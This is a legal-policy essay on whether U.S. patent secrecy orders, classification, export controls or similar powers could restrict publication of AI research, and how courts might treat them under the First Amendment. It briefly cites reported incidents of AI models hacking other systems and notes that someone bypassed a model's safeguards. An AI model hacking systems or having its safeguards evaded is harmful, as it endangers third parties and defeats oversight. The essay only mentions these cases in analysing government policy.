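The finding that secrecy reduces follow-on work probably applies to AI research that would otherwise be public, though the percentages may differ. AI researchers build on each other's papers and code much faster than inventors build on patents, so a three-year order could keep others from building on an idea for several generations of models. But many groups work on similar problems, and one of them might soon rediscover the idea.

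Both studies compare secrecy with disclosure, so their findings have little bearing on a method that a lab would have kept as a trade secret anyway. Gross's evidence on firms may be more relevant to the labs. If frequent orders led wartime companies to patent less in the affected fields, AI labs that already rely on trade secrets could more easily stop filing patent applications.

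## Whether an order on AI research would survive in court, and what other powers exist

No court has decided whether a secrecy order on a private inventor violates the First Amendment. If a court took up the question, the government would probably have trouble defending an order on a general AI training method, and less trouble defending one on an invention it could show was dangerous. But a court may never rule on this, partly because the government can lift the order before it does.

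### The free-speech argument

Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional. A secrecy order is a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it takes place, and the Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints are invalid. That presumption should be especially hard for the government to overcome when the speech is an inventor's own work and not a government secret.

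A secrecy order closely fits the Supreme Court's definition of a prior restraint. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Court described prior restraints as administrative and judicial orders that forbid certain communications in advance. A secrecy order forbids inventors to describe their inventions, and those who disobey can be imprisoned. Even James Parrett, who proposed in 2001 that the government use the Act against dangerous biotechnology, called an order "an obvious prior restraint on the dissemination of information".

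It is less certain how much AI research counts as speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not model weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody uses to communicate ideas. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged 1990s rules that required a license to publish an encryption program. Bernstein won, but the decision is not binding precedent, and its reasoning covered source code, which programmers read, rather than the object code that a machine runs. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

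If Mark and Scher are right, a secrecy order would be easiest to challenge where it stops a lab from publishing a paper or its training code, and harder where it stops the lab from releasing weights that might reveal the invention. They add that research at a company may get less protection than research at a university.

The presumption against prior restraints is best known from the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the government asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court said that prior restraints face a "heavy presumption" against their validity, and that the government had not overcome it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), however, the Court had accepted that a government at war could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. Justice Stewart, concurring in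 the Pentagon Papers case, would have allowed a restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher treat this as the test for restraining AI research, although it comes from a concurrence rather than the Court's opinion.

Nestor thinks a private inventor has a better case than the newspapers had in the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers were the government's own documents, which officials had already marked as secret, and the Supreme Court still let the newspapers print them. A private invention starts outside the government, and its patent application is one of about half a million filed each year. Courts are more willing to stop people from revealing other people's trade secrets or copying their work, but this does not help the government stop inventors from disclosing their own inventions.

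This is a good argument, but it leaves out a difference that favors the government. Nestor concedes that the newspapers were contributing to an intense political debate. A paper on how to train a model more cheaply is technical, so a judge might be less reluctant to block its publication.

### The government's replies

The government once persuaded a court to block the publication of technical information that came from outside the government. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret", an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland wrote it from public sources and interviews. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal district court in Wisconsin forbade the magazine to publish it. The judge reasoned that information destructive enough to threaten life itself could also end free speech.

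*The Progressive* shows that an inventor cannot win just by proving that the information is private. But it is a weak precedent, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same material, and no higher court ruled on it. In that case, the government could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which singled out nuclear weapons information and authorized injunctions to protect it, whereas the Invention Secrecy Act does not single out any subject.

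Mark and Scher doubt that restraints on AI research could pass Stewart's test without hard evidence. Everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI. The evidence has grown since then. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) refers to numerous recently disclosed incidents in which AI models hacked other systems.

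Even so, those incidents do not show that publishing a particular training method would do direct and immediate damage. Another developer would have to train a model with the method, and someone would then have to misuse that model or lose control of it. The government would have a much stronger case for secrecy if the invention were a tool for designing pathogens or a cheap way to remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download.

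The government might also ask for a less demanding test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and advice, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher use the case to argue that courts will accept some speculative harms as a reason to license AI models. The case is less useful for defending a secrecy order, because the ban covered help given to particular groups, while an inventor who publishes a paper is speaking to everyone.

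Another reply is that inventors apply for patents voluntarily. They could publish their work or keep it as a trade secret instead. On this view, an inventor who seeks a monopoly from the government accepts the risk of a secrecy order.

An inventor's choice to apply for a patent probably makes a secrecy order somewhat easier to defend, without exempting it from the First Amendment. The choice would matter more if an order only withheld the patent. An order also bars the inventor from disclosing the invention, and abandoning the application probably does not lift that bar. Courts have enforced secrecy agreements that intelligence officers signed when they took their jobs, but a patent applicant signs no such agreement.

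The procedure for imposing orders is also open to legal challenge. According to Mark and Scher, courts accept some licensing schemes for speech if they have clear standards, decisions come quickly, a court can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. Secrecy orders do poorly on these criteria, since they rest on an agency head's opinion and can take six months to arrive. It is then up to the inventor to get the order lifted, and the appeal does not go to a judge.

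Nestor accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order, and concludes that the Act as a whole may well be constitutional. A challenge to a single order on one invention would have a better chance. That seems right for AI, where an order might cover anything from a pathogen design tool to a slightly faster way to process training data.

### Why the courts have not decided

Nestor searched two legal databases and found only two cases in which someone had challenged a secrecy order under the First Amendment. In one, the plaintiff never identified an order. The other was *Damnjanovic v. Department of the Air Force* (2015).

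The Damnjanovics had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They sued for compensation and argued, in the alternative, that the order had violated their freedom of speech by stopping them from talking to potential customers. By then, the order was no longer in force. The Air Force argued that the speech claim was not a live dispute, because any injury was in the past and the Damnjanovics wanted only a declaration on this point, not damages. The court agreed and dismissed the claim without deciding whether the order had been constitutional. The suit ended in the $63,000 settlement.

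Nestor calls this a Catch-22, because inventors who obey an order until the government lifts it then lose their chance to challenge it. Suing before an order arrives is no easier, since an inventor would have to show that one was imminent and the screening is secret. Inventors who want an order may not get one either. In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), a man who had applied for a patent on a cheap way to separate uranium isotopes sued after the Defense and Energy departments refused to keep his application secret. The court found the danger of someone reading it "too remote and generalized" to give him standing. The court was deciding whether he could sue, not whether an agency could reasonably worry about such an application, so Nestor reads too much into this remark in thinking it calls all secrecy orders into question.

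The remaining option is to sue while the order is in force. The government can then invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and sometimes ends the case. But in *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court allowed a closed hearing for an inventor's compensation claim, as long as the hearing created no serious risk of revealing military secrets. Nestor notes that someone may already have raised the First Amendment in a case still under seal.

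A frontier lab could afford such a suit better than most inventors. It might also be able to continue the suit after the government lifted the order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man keep challenging his placement on the No Fly List after the government had removed him, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back. A lab with similar applications pending could argue that it too risked another order. The argument would be weaker if the lab had only one invention and had already published it.

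Nestor wants Congress to improve closed judicial review and to preserve an inventor's right to sue after an order ends. These changes would at least let a court decide whether an order on AI research is lawful.

### Proposals for secrecy in AI research

Parrett's *A Proactive Solution to the Inherent Dangers of Biotechnology* (2001) proposed using the Act to restrict disclosure of threatening biotechnology patents. Patent applications in biotechnology could be quite useful to someone making a weapon. This kind of proposal also has practical advantages. Congress has already granted the power, and the patent office already screens applications. An order can take effect before publication, and the inventor has a right to compensation, though it is hard to collect.

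Nobody appears to have published a similar proposal for AI, and the Act would suit AI less well than biotechnology. Biotechnology companies depend heavily on patents, partly because competitors can often analyze and copy a product once it is on sale. AI labs can more easily rely on trade secrecy, so more active use of the Act would reach fewer of the important inventions.

Mark and Scher focus on research rather than patents. They want lawmakers to consider letting agencies classify dangerous AI research, even if the researchers have no connection with the government. They find "no standing authority" for this. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also consider the Defense Production Act, a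 Korean War law that lets the president direct industrial resources to national defense, but conclude that it is meant to increase supplies, not to restrict research.

Their discussion of classification mentions the 1917 patent secrecy law in a footnote, but not the 1951 Act. The omission hardly affects their conclusion, since the Act depends on someone filing a patent application. An agency that tried to use secrecy orders as a general system for controlling AI research would invite an objection under the major questions doctrine. A single order on a filed application would be safer, because the statute plainly authorizes it.

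Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model. Under that Act, certain nuclear information is Restricted Data from the moment someone creates it, even if the government had no part in the work. An AI version could cover a training method that existed only on a lab's servers. They say Congress would have to exempt the responsible agency from some of the usual rulemaking procedures so that its rules could keep up with research. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more.

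Mark and Scher also describe a case in which research secrecy seems to have worked. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite could serve in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. But the Americans kept this secret voluntarily, and a bomb also required materials that few people could obtain. Mark and Scher admit that secrecy would be much harder to enforce in AI, where people can share and develop research on personal computers. Their proposal would also raise the same First Amendment problem as a secrecy order, but on a larger scale, because it would cover people who had never asked the government for anything.

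The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) surveys laws that could help the government track and license AI hardware and models. It deliberately includes long shots, such as a 1934 communications law that might let the president shut down computers in an emergency. None of its eleven sections discusses the Invention Secrecy Act. The omission may just reflect the survey's subject, since a secrecy order neither tracks nor licenses a model, but it does suggest that the Act has not been prominent in thinking about AI oversight.

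### Powers that do not depend on a patent

| Power | What it can reach | Main gap for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | An invention disclosed in a patent application | Inventions that nobody files |
| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | A lab's independent research |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons and materials information, whoever produces it | Almost all AI research |
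| Export controls | Unpublished software, data and models, patented or not | Published work, and disclosure among Americans |

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the limits on ordinary classification. An agency can classify what a lab does for it under contract, but not a method the lab developed on its own.

Restricted Data could matter for AI indirectly. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an advanced model might derive nuclear weapons information from public sources. In theory, the Department of Energy could then require a permit for any model likely to do so. The institute thinks such a requirement is somewhat unlikely and would be open to a First Amendment challenge. It would also target what a model can reveal about weapons, not the research behind the model.

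Export controls have the widest reach over a lab's unpatented work. The Commerce Department's rules cover software and data as well as goods, and they treat showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so they can restrict what a lab shares with its own foreign employees. The department can also impose a license requirement immediately, without a public rule, by sending a company an "is informed" letter, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022. However, the rules generally exempt anything already available to the public without restrictions, including open-source software. This exemption avoids most First Amendment disputes, but it also means the controls usually cannot stop a lab from publishing.

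### The government's actions in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on frontier AI and security. The order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing.

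Ten days later, the government used export controls on two models that the AI company Anthropic had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that other public models could find the same minor software flaws as Fable 5.

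The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority, probably through an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally uses such letters for exports to particular parties that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction, and the article calls the directive's breadth unprecedented.

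These controls are no longer in force. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter dated June 30 in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export the models. The German broadcaster DW reports that the company had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

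As Anthropic described it, the directive shut off a commercial product on the day the company received it, but did not forbid the company to explain its research to other Americans. A secrecy order could not have shut off the product, because such an order restricts disclosure and would probably have let customers keep using the models.

The review framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system, arguing that companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's statements support the claim that the government influenced the release, but they don't show what would have happened if the company had refused.

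The administration finalized its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could see it. Congress could replace the framework with a public process, but none of the major bills on frontier AI had become law by early December.
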